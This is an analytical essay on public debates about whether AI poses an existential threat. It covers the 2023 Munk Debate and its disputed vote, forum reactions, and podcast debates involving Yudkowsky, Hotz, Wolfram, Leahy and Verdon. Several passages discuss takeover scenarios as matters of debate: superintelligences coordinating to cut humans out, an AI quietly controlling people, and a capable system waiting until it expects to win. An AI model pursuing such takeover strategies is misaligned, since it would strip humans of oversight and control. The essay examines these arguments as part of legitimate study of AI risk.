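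The argument from common sense has a well-known gap, which advocates quickly pointed out after the debate. A machine might understand what people want but have no reason to care, a possibility Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for. On stage, Mitchell's opponents did say that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse, but they never quite explained the difference between understanding a wish and sharing it. Explaining it would probably have been the most useful thing they could have done for that audience.

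LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed with each other. LeCun expected human-level AI and thought engineers could make it safe, while Mitchell thought it was a long way off. When Tegmark pressed for probabilities, LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in a hundred million. Mitchell said the risk was low but wouldn't give a number.

### What they said before going on stage

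In the interviews for The Hub, Griffiths asked each speaker which opposing argument they found most credible. The question is a decent small test of whether people have taken their opponents seriously, and nobody did very well on it. Only Mitchell named an opposing argument outright. She said the only plausible scenario was a bad actor using AI, then explained why she didn't believe it. LeCun picked the question of how to design safe AI, but said he wasn't worried because he had a solution.

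Neither advocate named a skeptical argument. Tegmark said that his pessimism came largely from how flippant people had been about the risk, and that this was changing. Bengio talked about regulation and the persistence of climate activists. In fairness to both, Griffiths had asked a long question and had himself suggested regulation as a possible answer. Still, the question gave them an easy chance to show openness, and neither took it.

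Griffiths also asked LeCun what he would need to see to become concerned. LeCun described how Hinton had changed his mind and explained why he disagreed with Hinton, but never said what would change his own view.

Bengio gave the most direct reason for taking part. Asked whether humanity would regulate AI in time, he said, "I have to try my best, and that's why I'm having this debate." Tegmark said he spoke out because he thought a very good future was still possible. Mitchell worried that talk of extinction would distort how people thought about AI and deprive them of some of its benefits. LeCun said only what he hoped to persuade the audience of. These are all reasons to address the public, and none of the four mentioned learning from the other side. On stage, though, Bengio said he was open to being convinced that he needn't worry, but that nobody had yet convinced him.

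### The two votes

The audience voted on their phones at the start, with 67% for the motion and 33% against. In response to a second question, 92% said the debate might change their minds. Griffiths called that extraordinary and possibly a record for the series.

The voting page failed at the end of the debate. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording, the moderator then asked for a show of hands, promised that everyone who had bought a ticket would get a ballot by email within 24 hours, and called the debate a draw for now.

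Three different results then circulated. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) started from the 61% to 39% he had found at the end of the video. Munk Debates later updated its page, and a commenter on his post copied the new figures, 64% to 36%, with the skeptics winning by 4%. Global Nerdy also reported 4%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) now gives the swing as 3%.

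Rounding alone may explain the difference between 3 and 4, as the commenter guessed. If support fell from 67.4% to 63.8%, for instance, the drop of 3.6 points would round to 4, but the rounded shares, 67% and 64%, are 3 points apart.

The organizers made a worse error. Six days after the event, Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. But 3% is the net change, and people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. In an audience of 1,000 with 670 for the motion, support would fall to 640 if 30 supporters switched and nobody else did. It would also fall to 640 if 200 supporters and 170 opponents switched, but then 370 people would have changed their minds. Three percent is therefore the minimum share who switched, assuming the same people voted both times.

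### How much a three-point fall means

Part of any difference between two polls is luck in who happens to answer. For two independent polls with shares p₁ and p₂ and n voters in each, the typical size of this chance difference, the standard error, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

With shares of 67% and 64% and 500 voters in each poll, the standard error of the difference is 3.0 percentage points, so the fall in Toronto would be one standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time. With 2,000 voters in each poll, the standard error halves to 1.5 points, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. Nobody has published the number of email votes, so it is impossible to tell which case is closer to the truth.

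The two votes weren't really independent, since many of the same people took part in both. If everybody had voted twice, the three-point fall would be the actual change in the hall, but not everybody did, so some of it could be due to luck in who voted. One audience member wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many advocates post, that the page hadn't loaded for the second vote and that far fewer people had probably voted at the end.

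A larger poll wouldn't fix the problem, because who replied matters more than how many did. In the same example of 1,000 voters, suppose nobody changed their mind. If half of the motion's 670 supporters answered the email and 57% of its 330 opponents did, the count would be 335 to 188, or 64% to 36%. The entire swing could have occurred because people who thought their side had won were slightly more eager to vote.

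Even a real fall in support wouldn't show that the skeptics argued better. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the side that starts with more supporters has more to lose. If each team won over 9% of the other's supporters, the motion would lose about 60 votes per thousand and gain about 30, so support would drop by three points. The skeptics in Toronto had this advantage because they started in the minority. One LessWrong reader thought novelty had helped Hanson, but the Toronto skeptics' arguments were fairly familiar.

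The first vote is also hard to interpret. A commenter under von Wendt's post wondered whether 67% reflected any opinion about AI in particular. An audience might say the same about gene editing or nanotechnology, because any powerful new technology is frightening. The Yale survey of 119 chief executives that Taylor reported that month, in which 42% thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, suggests at least that the worry was already circulating before Tegmark and Bengio spoke.

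So the votes can't show that the audience moved towards the skeptics. They are even weaker evidence that the debate won people over to the extinction thesis, because that side lost support in every version of the result.

### "What went wrong?"

Von Wendt, who does outreach on AI risk, had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. In a LessWrong post, he told readers that he was heavily biased and asked what had gone wrong. He also looked for evidence that the result was worse for his side than the official figures showed. He counted the raised hands of the people sitting behind the stage and found nearly a tie.

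Much of his answer concerns tactics. He thought the disagreement between LeCun and Mitchell might have helped their side, because LeCun seemed like the reasonable man in the middle. He suggested that the advocates also bring someone more extreme next time, perhaps Yudkowsky, to make Bengio look moderate. He also wanted them to prepare replies to "counter-heuristics", his word for rules of thumb such as that people have always been afraid of new technology. He worried that the debate had looked balanced to outsiders, though he thought only one side was arguing from science and reason. Complaints of false balance usually come from critics who don't want the extinction thesis on a stage at all, but here an advocate was complaining about the skeptics.

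This is how a campaign reviews a lost vote, with little thought that the audience might have heard good objections. Von Wendt also wrote that he didn't know whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or came with his job at Meta. In Nguyen's terms, he was discounting a speaker rather than an argument. But in the same paragraph he said his opinion of LeCun had improved as he watched, because LeCun recognized how powerful advanced AI could be and accepted that there were things nobody must do with it.

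The comments are more mixed. Bengio himself wrote to correct von Wendt's table of the speakers' positions, which listed his estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. He explained that the figure was for superhuman AI, and that he had got it from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety. He added that he had read a few AI safety papers over about a decade and had only recently begun to write on the subject. Both corrections made his side look less impressive. The first replaced a frightening number with a less frightening one, and the second undercut von Wendt's claim that Bengio was drawing on decades of research into the problem. Von Wendt thanked him and changed the table.

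Another reader objected to von Wendt's remark in the post that he would have counted himself among the 8% who weren't prepared to change their minds. "But this is LessWrong!" the reader protested, and called the attitude corrosive. Von Wendt answered that he had phrased it badly. He said he hadn't expected to hear anything new because he already knew the four speakers' views, but an astonishing and verifiable fact might well have changed his mind. The exchange shows that the community has a norm against closed-mindedness and that members enforce it on their own side, at least when somebody breaks it so openly.

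The harshest comment came from a skeptic who had watched the same debate and reached the opposite conclusion. He found Tegmark's arguments full of straw men and thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points. Even so, he had moved towards Bengio's position, mostly because the skeptics told him nothing he didn't already know and agree with. The post moved him the other way, and he now thought LessWrong was an echo chamber that made its members worse at judging reality, at least on this topic.

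Von Wendt argued with the skeptic at length. When the skeptic noticed "a wave of downvotes", he offered to continue in private. Von Wendt told him to carry on in public, saying that he had received plenty of downvotes himself and that these exchanges helped him see why people didn't understand him. Several replies now read only "canceled", so later readers can follow only part of the argument. The downvotes fit the cult charge fairly well, but von Wendt was more welcoming than the voters, and his encouragement doesn't fit it.

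Further down, a commenter who described himself as closest to LeCun made a more technical objection. He accepted the orthogonality thesis but called it very weak evidence of danger, since it shows only that a bad outcome is possible. Von Wendt conceded that nothing about existential risk follows from the thesis alone. He still thought it was a good reply to the claim that intelligence would make a machine benevolent, and the skeptic agreed. This exchange was better than any the four professors had on the subject on stage.

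One commenter in the thread attacked Melanie Mitchell's views at length, having confused her with Meg Mitchell, a different AI researcher. The commenter then linked to a video that featured neither of them, an interview with Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who are known for their work on AI's present harms. The commenter, who was part of the community, had apparently mixed up the critics, and apologized and crossed out the names.

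### Talking past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, wrote the most careful response. He listed five ways in which the two teams had talked past each other:

- LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark said people had to admit the risk so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compared this with fires in cities, which rarely spread nowadays. That reassures a resident, but the fire chief still has to think about it every day.
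- The speakers kept drifting to how soon dangerous AI might arrive, and whether chatbots would lead to it, though the motion mentioned neither.
- Both teams made real arguments in ways that also signaled which kind of person ought to agree with them.
- They slid from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it.
- Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which is a claim about what deserves attention and not about whether the danger is real.

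Byrnes's second complaint was mainly about his own side. He thought Bengio had come close to conceding that the risk matters only if superhuman AI is less than twenty years away. Byrnes wrote that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. Bengio seems to have agreed. He had told The Hub that he would worry even if the technology were twenty years off, because preparing takes so long, and that people should start work whether they had three years or thirty. The audience may have heard a weaker version of Bengio's case than the one he held.

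Byrnes was harder on Mitchell's argument that existential risk distracts from present harms. He argued that if AI has a better than 10% chance of killing everyone within fifty years, as he believed, it deserves attention whatever else is going wrong, and that if the chance is negligible, there's no reason to discuss it at all. Mitchell's argument therefore works only for someone who has already rejected the motion. That logic seems right, but she might fairly reply that attention is limited, and that if she is correct about the risk, the people AI harms today lose out. One of Byrnes's readers defended her on this point, writing that a society has to set priorities and that bad actors benefit when it doesn't.

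Byrnes then tried to identify the cruxes. He thought his disagreement with LeCun depended almost entirely on whether the proposed design would produce an obedient machine. Byrnes believed it would produce one that pursued its own interests. If he could persuade LeCun of that, LeCun's other arguments would mostly fail, including the one about good people having better AI, because they would have no good AI to use. With Mitchell, he would start by arguing that nobody can be 99% sure what AI research won't achieve in thirty years, and that thirty years is still the foreseeable future. He would also question her demand for scientific evidence. If telescopes showed a fleet of alien ships approaching, he argued, no tested model could give the odds that the aliens would wipe us out, but calling those odds negligible would still be foolish.

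Byrnes's response is close to what an open community should produce after a debate. He criticized his own side by name, described his opponents' reasons in terms they might recognize, and identified a technical question on which LeCun could turn out to be right. He was an onlooker with a few days to write, while the speakers had three minutes each for rebuttal and a crowd to win over.

### A debate worth having for its own sake?

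Von Wendt had also posted his piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a skeptic of AI doom assessed all four speakers. The skeptic thought Bengio did best because he stayed calm, emphasized his own uncertainty and concentrated on misuse. LeCun did better than the skeptic expected, but should have told the audience that his plan for controllable AI was speculative. In the skeptic's view, Tegmark relied too much on authority and annoyed people by asking for probabilities, and Mitchell seemed underprepared. The skeptic also objected to von Wendt's description of Mitchell as aggressive, arguing that she had politely stated an honest opinion, and warned that such hostility could damage the movement's intellectual health. The two eventually agreed that it is fine to call something nonsense if you give reasons, but they still disagreed about whether Mitchell had given any.

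Another commenter there thought it was a mistake to ask who had won. They believed such debates were valuable for "normalising" AI risk as a subject that people could legitimately argue about in public, outside LessWrong and a few corners of Twitter. Von Wendt agreed.

Critics of platforming fear this effect, but the comment on an advocates' forum described it as a benefit. The speakers had nothing to do with the comment, but it explains how advocates could lose the vote and still be content with the evening. The motion presented the extinction thesis to a full concert hall as something on which two Turing Award winners disagreed, and a week later Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023) made the whole 93 minutes available as a podcast. LeCun and Mitchell gained the same exposure for their reply. One broken vote can't show how much such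 exposure helps fringe ideas in general, which would take research on debate audiences.

### An unpersuaded economist in the audience

The economist Joshua Gans attended the debate and wrote about it the next day in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*. He sided with the skeptics both before and after the debate, but found all four speakers superficial. He thought Bengio and Mitchell agreed more than they realized, and that their remaining disagreement was between optimism and pessimism, with no solid evidence that might have brought them together.

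A yes-or-no ballot misses changes of mind that don't switch a vote. Gans stayed on LeCun's side, but LeCun made him "very nervous" about leaving safety to scientists, which LeCun can't have intended. Gans was worried about nearer dangers than superintelligence, so his worry didn't bear on the motion. The skeptic on LessWrong who moved slightly towards Bengio's view and the advocate who came to think better of LeCun also didn't change sides.

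Gans then gave three arguments that nobody had made on stage. Unlike Mitchell, he assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence would arrive.

The first is that it would have little reason to kill people. War would use up resources, most of the universe's resources are elsewhere, and a patient machine that didn't yet know what it might need from the Earth would avoid wrecking it. This is a decent reply to stories about deliberate extermination, but it is weaker against Tegmark's rainforest example, where the victims are a side effect. Gans also accepted that the machine might control people by other means, probably without their noticing. Under the definition Griffiths read out, a permanent loss of control could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so this concession brought Gans closer to the motion than he seems to have intended.

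His second argument is that a superintelligent machine would face the same problem with its successors that humans face with it. It couldn't be sure that an upgraded version would share its goals, so it would either stop improving itself or proceed slowly. This favors Hanson's slower transition in his dispute with Yudkowsky. But it provides only a delay, and a shorter one if the machine is better than people at solving the problem.

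The third is a version of the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about aliens. Civilizations that destroyed themselves with bombs or germs would leave nothing for us to see, but hostile superintelligences would survive their makers and spread. They have had billions of years to do so, and none has arrived. Gans took some comfort from this, though he acknowledged that no friendly ones have arrived either. Their absence is equally consistent with there being very few civilizations of any kind, in which case it is not evidence of how dangerous their machines would be.

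### Where the speakers stand in 2026

Tegmark wanted a pause at the time of the 2023 Toronto debate, and he has gone further since. His institute has released a Statement on Superintelligence, and in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* he and Ball, a policy writer, debate whether to ban superintelligence. Bengio has also kept up his public work, including a talk on where AI is heading and everyone's responsibility for it, CSPS's *Reflections by Yoshua Bengio* (2025), which the Canadian government's training school for civil servants published in October 2025.

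Mitchell never said how long "the foreseeable future" was, so her forecast has no deadline. LeCun predicted that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would be gone within five years, by June 2028. For now they remain the main product of the leading AI companies, though LeCun still doubts that they can reach human-level intelligence.

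## Podcast debates with prominent skeptics, 2023 and 2024

Podcast debates between two people lasted from ninety minutes to more than four hours, with no vote at the end. The four speakers at the Munk Debate had at most 23 minutes each. Yudkowsky debated the programmer George Hotz in August 2023 and the scientist Stephen Wolfram in November 2024. In early 2024, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who leads a movement for faster technological progress.

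### Hotz on how fast the danger could arrive

Hotz became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone and later founded companies that make driver-assistance software and AI computers. He and Yudkowsky debated live on Twitter and YouTube for 90 minutes on 15 August 2023. Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023), a summary of the video, showed about 202,000 views in June 2026.

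The host, Dwarkesh Patel, was a mild skeptic. He had interviewed Yudkowsky for four hours earlier that year, and in the notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* he pointed listeners to the part where they argued over "the main reasons I still think doom is unlikely". He said he would mostly stay out of the debate between Yudkowsky and Hotz, so Hotz chose most of the topics and raised one objection after another while Yudkowsky defended a fixed position.

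Hotz began by granting that an AI could improve itself and that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, which Mitchell had in effect disputed in Toronto. He also said that intelligences billions of times smarter than humanity would mean trouble. But he thought it was an extraordinary claim that an AI on a server farm could suddenly become powerful enough to kill everyone with "diamond nanobots", microscopic machines that Yudkowsky often uses as an example of what a superintelligence might build.

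Yudkowsky answered that his argument doesn't need a sudden jump, because a slow route leads to the same outcome if machines end up far enough ahead of people. He asked Hotz how large a gap would be fatal. Hotz kept returning to timing, arguing that people need to know it to decide when to shut the machines down, that extra years would help them solve alignment, and that a politician would reasonably want to know whether the danger was one year away or a thousand. Yudkowsky said the endpoint was much easier to predict than the date. He added that he had seen the people working on alignment and didn't expect them to succeed even with extra years.

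Several times Hotz announced that they agreed there would be no explosive takeoff. Each time Yudkowsky replied that he had only said it wasn't a crux for him, not that he agreed. A LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, said Hotz was right that timing is important but wrong to treat the lack of a known date as a reason to think the date was decades off. It also said the debaters had treated sudden takeoff too superficially. Both criticisms seem fair, since timing matters a great deal to what anyone should do about a danger, even though it may not decide whether the danger exists.

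The day after the debate, Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), estimated in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* that all the world's machines could perform 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is 10²¹ calculations per second) and all its people 160,000. The machines would need about 16 doublings to catch up. Factories were adding about 0.5 zettaflops a year, a quarter of the existing stock, so he assumed a doubling every four years. At that rate, machines would match humanity's computing power in about 64 years.

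The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If computing power doubles every year, the 64 years shrink to 16. His figure for humans is about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for each brain, and a LessWrong commenter thought even 10¹⁶ was too high by a factor of ten or a hundred. Dividing the human total by a hundred leaves only about ten doublings. Yudkowsky also objected to adding people up in this way, saying that people combine badly. Hotz cited the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people voting on moves over the internet, and said the crowd would have won with more practice. Yudkowsky said no crowd, however well practised, could beat the chess program Stockfish.

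Hotz, the skeptic, concluded that the economy might double every two years as machines took over the work, and that this "sounds awesome". At that rate, which was his slow scenario, the economy would be about a thousand times larger after twenty years.

Hotz and Yudkowsky also argued about how far machines could surpass the brain. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Hotz thought evolution had brought the brain close to this limit, while Yudkowsky thought the brain was about a million times less efficient. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each calculation uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, nearly 700,000 times the limit for a single bit. One calculation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller. The same LessWrong commenter put it at around ten thousand, which still makes Yudkowsky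 much closer than Hotz.

### Would the machines fight one another?

Hotz's other main argument was that superintelligences would have no reason to unite against humanity. People fight wars with each other, so he questioned why a war would be between humans and machines. Yudkowsky replied by comparing people to planets. Some AIs would be moons that could help them, but others would be suns, which no collection of planets and moons could outweigh. He expected these most powerful AIs to work together because war is wasteful. If both sides could predict how a war would end, they could agree to divide things accordingly and keep whatever the fighting would have destroyed. Humans would be left out of the deal because they would be too weak for the AIs to need their agreement.

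Hotz answered with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When they play only once, neither can punish the other later, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get 1 point instead of 3. Yudkowsky thought superintelligences would find a way to cooperate anyway. Hotz wrote that he was 99% sure this was impossible for complex systems in the real world with limited time.

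MIRI researchers had worked on this problem by studying programs that can read each other's source code. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, so it defects against anything that always defects. Two copies of it cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that the proof exists.

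Hotz knew of this research and had two objections. He couldn't see how practical AI systems would prove such things about one another, because he expected them to remain "inscrutable weight matrices", huge tables of numbers like today's neural networks. He also wrote that the last thing he would do in a negotiation is show the other side his source code.

LessWrong commenters took his second objection seriously. Some defended the research, saying that an AI needn't reveal itself because it could send a simple, readable program to negotiate for it. Others asked what would make anyone honour the result. One called for a working example that took little computing power and was hard to exploit, and recalled that a program choosing at random had won a prisoner's dilemma tournament in 2013. Another said the main problem was how an AI could know that the code it had been shown was the code actually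 running, and was surprised that so many LessWrong readers thought the research worked without an answer to this. Members of the community were pressing a critic's point against its best-known institute, which a closed group would find hard to do.

Hotz was delighted to have found an "empirical point of disagreement", whether superintelligences can cooperate, and called it the whole crux. It was probably a crux only for him. He thought that if they can't cooperate, they will be too busy with each other to bother with humans. Patel asked why that would save humanity even if it were true. He had asked earlier why an AI that began by dismantling other planets wouldn't dismantle the Earth later, and Hotz had said that was a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky closed with an argument that didn't depend on whether AIs can cooperate. He argued that if none of them wants people to survive,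 no arrangement of them will produce a future with people in it. He compared the plan of playing AIs off against each other to a perpetual motion machine, which fails for a simple reason however complicated its gears are.

Yudkowsky made some smaller concessions, agreeing that a bioweapon would have trouble killing everyone and that the international control of AI chips he was asking for sounded terrifying.

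### What listeners made of it

In *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2023) thought Hotz had lost, mainly because his argument was so hard to pin down. He was also annoyed with both men and with debates of this kind. He thought a useful debate would take one disagreement at a time, with a position and rebuttal from each side, and establish whether the point was resolved before moving on. Instead, he had heard the same positions restated dozens of times, which he compared to an old martial arts film in which nobody simply hits the other person.

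Miessler found Yudkowsky's case convincing and frightening, but he raised an objection he was surprised not to hear more often from skeptics. He argued that doing anything right on the first attempt is hard, and that this should also apply to an AI trying to take over. He imagined someone using an AI agent to hire a swarm of armed drones and kill an activist in Trafalgar Square, followed by copycat attacks within days, then arrests and new laws. Such early failures would be highly visible and give people a chance to respond. This is a better argument that there is time to respond than Hotz's arithmetic, although an advocate could answer that a sufficiently capable system would wait until it expected to win.

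At least one LessWrong reader, who had expected human-level AI within one to three years, reported moving that estimate closer to ten after listening to Hotz. Another commenter thought both men had relied on weak central arguments, and asked why Yudkowsky wasn't explaining himself better if he considered it so obvious that nobody can align neural networks.

### Leahy and Verdon

Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, and had become well known online under the name Beff Jezos. *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, from the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), billed Leahy as the "world's second-most famous AI doomer".

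Verdon's main argument was political. He wanted growth and adaptability, and he saw heavy regulation and central control as the greater danger. He argued that society stays safe when power is spread widely enough that nobody can dominate. Leahy first attacked the philosophy of the e/acc movement, which draws on physics to argue that life and civilization tend to expand and use more energy. The two spent about ten minutes on the distinction between "is" and "ought", which holds that how things are doesn't by itself establish how they should be. Even if civilization does tend to grow, people still have to decide which kinds of growth they want.

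They then turned to whether the designs of an F-16 fighter jet should be open source, and from there to offense and defense, which was probably the crux. Verdon's balance of power works if spreading a technology helps defenders at least as much as attackers. If one attacker can do more damage than many defenders can prevent, wider access makes everyone less safe. LeCun had relied on a similar assumption in Toronto when he said that good people would have better AI.

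The debate ran for more than two and a half hours, but little of it was about the extinction thesis. The longest section in Machine Learning Street Talk's list of contents, at about 36 minutes, is on institutions and regulation. Existential risk first appears as a heading at 2 hours 32 minutes and takes up about nine minutes before the conclusion. The Munk speakers had also drifted off the subject, but they had a motion to return to.

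The host, Tim Scarfe, had some incentive to stage a clash of personalities. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Connor Leahy*, a follow-up episode that included behind-the-scenes footage from the day of the debate, the show was then funded entirely by donations through Patreon, a site where fans pay creators for extras. Those extras included interviews with the debaters before and after the event. But the show also had the debate mapped by the Society Library, an organization that charts the arguments in public controversies, and a map of arguments is unlikely to be made for spectacle.

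### Wolfram and the meaning of "bad"

Wolfram created the mathematical software Mathematica and has spent decades studying simple programs that behave in complicated ways. His conversation with Yudkowsky on the same podcast came out on 11 November 2024 and lasted 4 hours 18 minutes (Machine Learning Street Talk, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, 2024).

Much of what Wolfram said came from an idea he calls computational irreducibility, which is that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run them step by step. One of his examples is a rule for coloring a row of squares black or white according to their neighbors. The rule fits on one line, yet nobody has found a general way to predict the pattern without producing it. If AI systems are irreducible in this way, no inspection can show for certain what they will do. But the world is irreducible too, so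 even a very intelligent machine can't foresee everything. Wolfram added that he had long been used to computers that were smarter than he was in some ways, and that he regarded the universe as smarter than he was too.

This argument supports advocates about as well as skeptics, since a machine that nobody can predict is not obviously safe. A machine's limited foresight is little protection either, since a chess program can't calculate a whole game but still beats the best human players.

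*Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a blog post published the day after the episode, lists its contents with timestamps, so the time spent on each subject can be estimated. Chapters on what it means for a machine to have goals or motives take up about 47 minutes, and those on consciousness, ethics and what is valuable take up about another 28. Chapters that mention existential risk or extinction in their titles total about 35 minutes, some 14% of the episode, and 22 of those minutes come after the three-and-a-half-hour mark. Mathematical truth and quantum mechanics also take up a good deal of time. Chapter titles are a rough guide because the subjects overlap, but they fit what listeners reported.

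*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a long LessWrong post whose writer believes AI will probably kill everyone, describes the pattern. When Yudkowsky said that an AI would do bad things, Wolfram would ask what "bad" really is. When Yudkowsky spoke of an AI wanting something, Wolfram worried that this treated a machine as a person. The writer found the first hour incredibly frustrating. In the writer's view, Yudkowsky could have set aside the question of what is bad in itself and simply said that people don't want to die, so they should find out whether they will. One commenter summed up Yudkowsky's frustration as telling Wolfram that the forest was on fire and hearing that they must first define fire. (This was the commenter's paraphrase from memory.)

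The discussion of definitions was partly useful. Wolfram wouldn't accept talk of wanting, so the two spoke more abstractly, asking which of all possible goals would be dangerous if something very capable pursued them. Wolfram also worked out for himself how training might go wrong if small accidental quirks in a learning algorithm produced unwanted behavior later. The LessWrong writer admitted that the detours may have been necessary to reach these points. The blogger, who had expected the two men to talk past each other, thought they worked hard to understand one another and finally managed it in the fourth hour. He also thought the interesting part would fit into about 2,000 words.

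By then Yudkowsky and Wolfram had more or less found their crux, which was whether an arbitrary goal, pursued by something very intelligent, is usually fatal to humans. Yudkowsky thought it was, for the reasons behind instrumental convergence. Wolfram compared AI goals to mollusk shells. The possible shapes form a large space, evolution has filled much of it, and each shape ends up with some role in its environment. By this analogy, a world with many AI goals would be strange but not necessarily deadly. Near the end, Wolfram told Yudkowsky to firm up his back-of-the-envelope calculations because they didn't share intuitions.

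This advice exasperated the LessWrong writer, since Yudkowsky had already spent three hours trying to firm up those intuitions. But the request was reasonable, because someone who claims to be as sure of the outcome as Yudkowsky does should be able to show an outsider the steps that lead to it. He objects even to the phrase "AI risk". MIRI (2025) quotes him as saying that nobody would say "asteroid risk" about an asteroid heading straight for Earth.

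Wolfram acknowledged that AI might pose some danger, but he wasn't persuaded, and said near the end that he couldn't process much of the discussion in real time. One impressed commenter took this to mean he would think it over afterward. The commenter gave a 20% chance that Wolfram would publicly oppose ambitious AI research within 18 months and a 6% chance that he would become more optimistic.

### Ng's conversations with Hinton and Bengio

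In spring 2023, many AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That June, the month of the Munk Debate, another prominent skeptic, Andrew Ng, wrote in a letter called *Existential Risk?* that he respected signatories such as Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning research team, then asked publicly who had a thoughtful case for the risk and whom he should talk to.

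He recorded short conversations with both men. Analytics India Magazine reported that he and Hinton agreed that AI researchers should try to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had done on climate change. They also agreed that AI models understand the world to some extent, and suggested that researchers could settle other such technical questions one at a time. He and Bengio agreed that a good next step would be to describe concrete scenarios in which AI could do serious harm.

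These results are modest, but they are agreements on what to do next, which neither Hotz nor Wolfram reached with Yudkowsky. Asking for the other side's best spokesman is also a better start than answering whoever turns up. The conversations had no motion to debate and no opponent to beat, so neither participant lost anything by conceding a point. But two people looking for common ground can avoid the hardest questions. Ng and Hinton could agree that the field needed a consensus without getting any closer to agreeing on what it should be.

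The goodwill faded within five months, as Ng and Hinton went from listing technical questions to arguing about motives. By 31 October 2023, Ng was saying that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open-source AI (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Hinton replied publicly that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which didn't fit Ng's explanation. Ng may have been right about some companies' lobbying, but a company's motives are weak evidence of whether Hinton's argument is sound.

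### The podcast compared with the stage

More time helps only if somebody spends it on the disagreement. The Munk speakers had too little time to explain the difference between understanding a human wish and sharing it. Yudkowsky and Wolfram had enough to reach a comparable point, but needed about three hours of it to get there. Neither Patel nor Scarfe made the debaters finish one question before starting another, as Miessler wanted. Patel's few interventions were among the most useful moments of the Hotz debate, which suggests that he could have helped by staying less out of the way. The hand signals that Yudkowsky and Irving later used would also have saved Wolfram's listeners some time. (Liron Shapira, whose programme *Doom Debates* began in 2024, solves the problem differently by arguing one side himself.)

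Without a vote, debaters don't have to defend their share of the audience and nobody can mistake a three-point swing for a verdict, but there is also no measure of persuasion. The people who left comments had chosen to watch for hours and then write about it, and many already belonged to one camp. Their comments can show that an argument reached a listener, as Hotz's did, but not how many it reached. Ticket buyers in Toronto came for the subject, whereas podcast listeners may have come for Hotz or Patel, so a famous guest brings the extinction thesis to people who wouldn't have looked for it.

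These opponents were clearly there partly because they were famous, but all three were worth hearing for other reasons. Hotz had prepared answers to many of Yudkowsky's usual examples, Verdon, who debated Leahy, spoke for a movement with real followers, and Wolfram is an original thinker about computation. But none of them was a specialist in AI safety, and listeners noticed. Under the post on the Wolfram discussion, one commenter complained that Wolfram hadn't done the reading and asked whether Yudkowsky had ever debated a better-prepared optimist. Another reader searched using a chatbot and found the Hotz debate, a panel discussion, and a debate with Destiny, a political streamer who had no background in the subject.

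Some critics did know the arguments. In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, described a 2023 podcast roundtable with Yudkowsky and the psychologist Gary Marcus, hosted by the writer Coleman Hughes. Aaronson sometimes sided with Marcus against Yudkowsky and sometimes with Yudkowsky against Marcus. He guessed that Hughes had wanted people with widely different views who still accepted that AI could go catastrophically wrong. Choosing guests this way improves the discussion but leaves out anyone who rejects that premise, the same limitation as with Hanson and Irving.

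Expertise doesn't guarantee a better conversation. The LessWrong post describes Wolfram as less frustrating than Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky in MIRI's 2021 discussions and knew the community's ideas thoroughly. Wolfram at least followed the question of where strange goals might come from. One commenter preferred Wolfram because he was visibly encountering some of these arguments for the first time, while experienced debaters repeat thoughts they have had many times.

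Several listeners put part of the blame on Yudkowsky. A commenter who mostly faulted Wolfram also said that Yudkowsky's style doesn't persuade people who haven't already spent time with his ideas, and that he dwells too long on contrived examples. More seriously, the post's writer had heard Yudkowsky argue with one person after another and still didn't know why Yudkowsky thought building a safe AI was even harder than the writer did. His opponents kept proposing clever solutions that he had rejected years before, and he kept explaining why they wouldn't work, so nobody asked him why he thought the problem was so hard.

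## Doom Debates: a channel built on arguing about extinction

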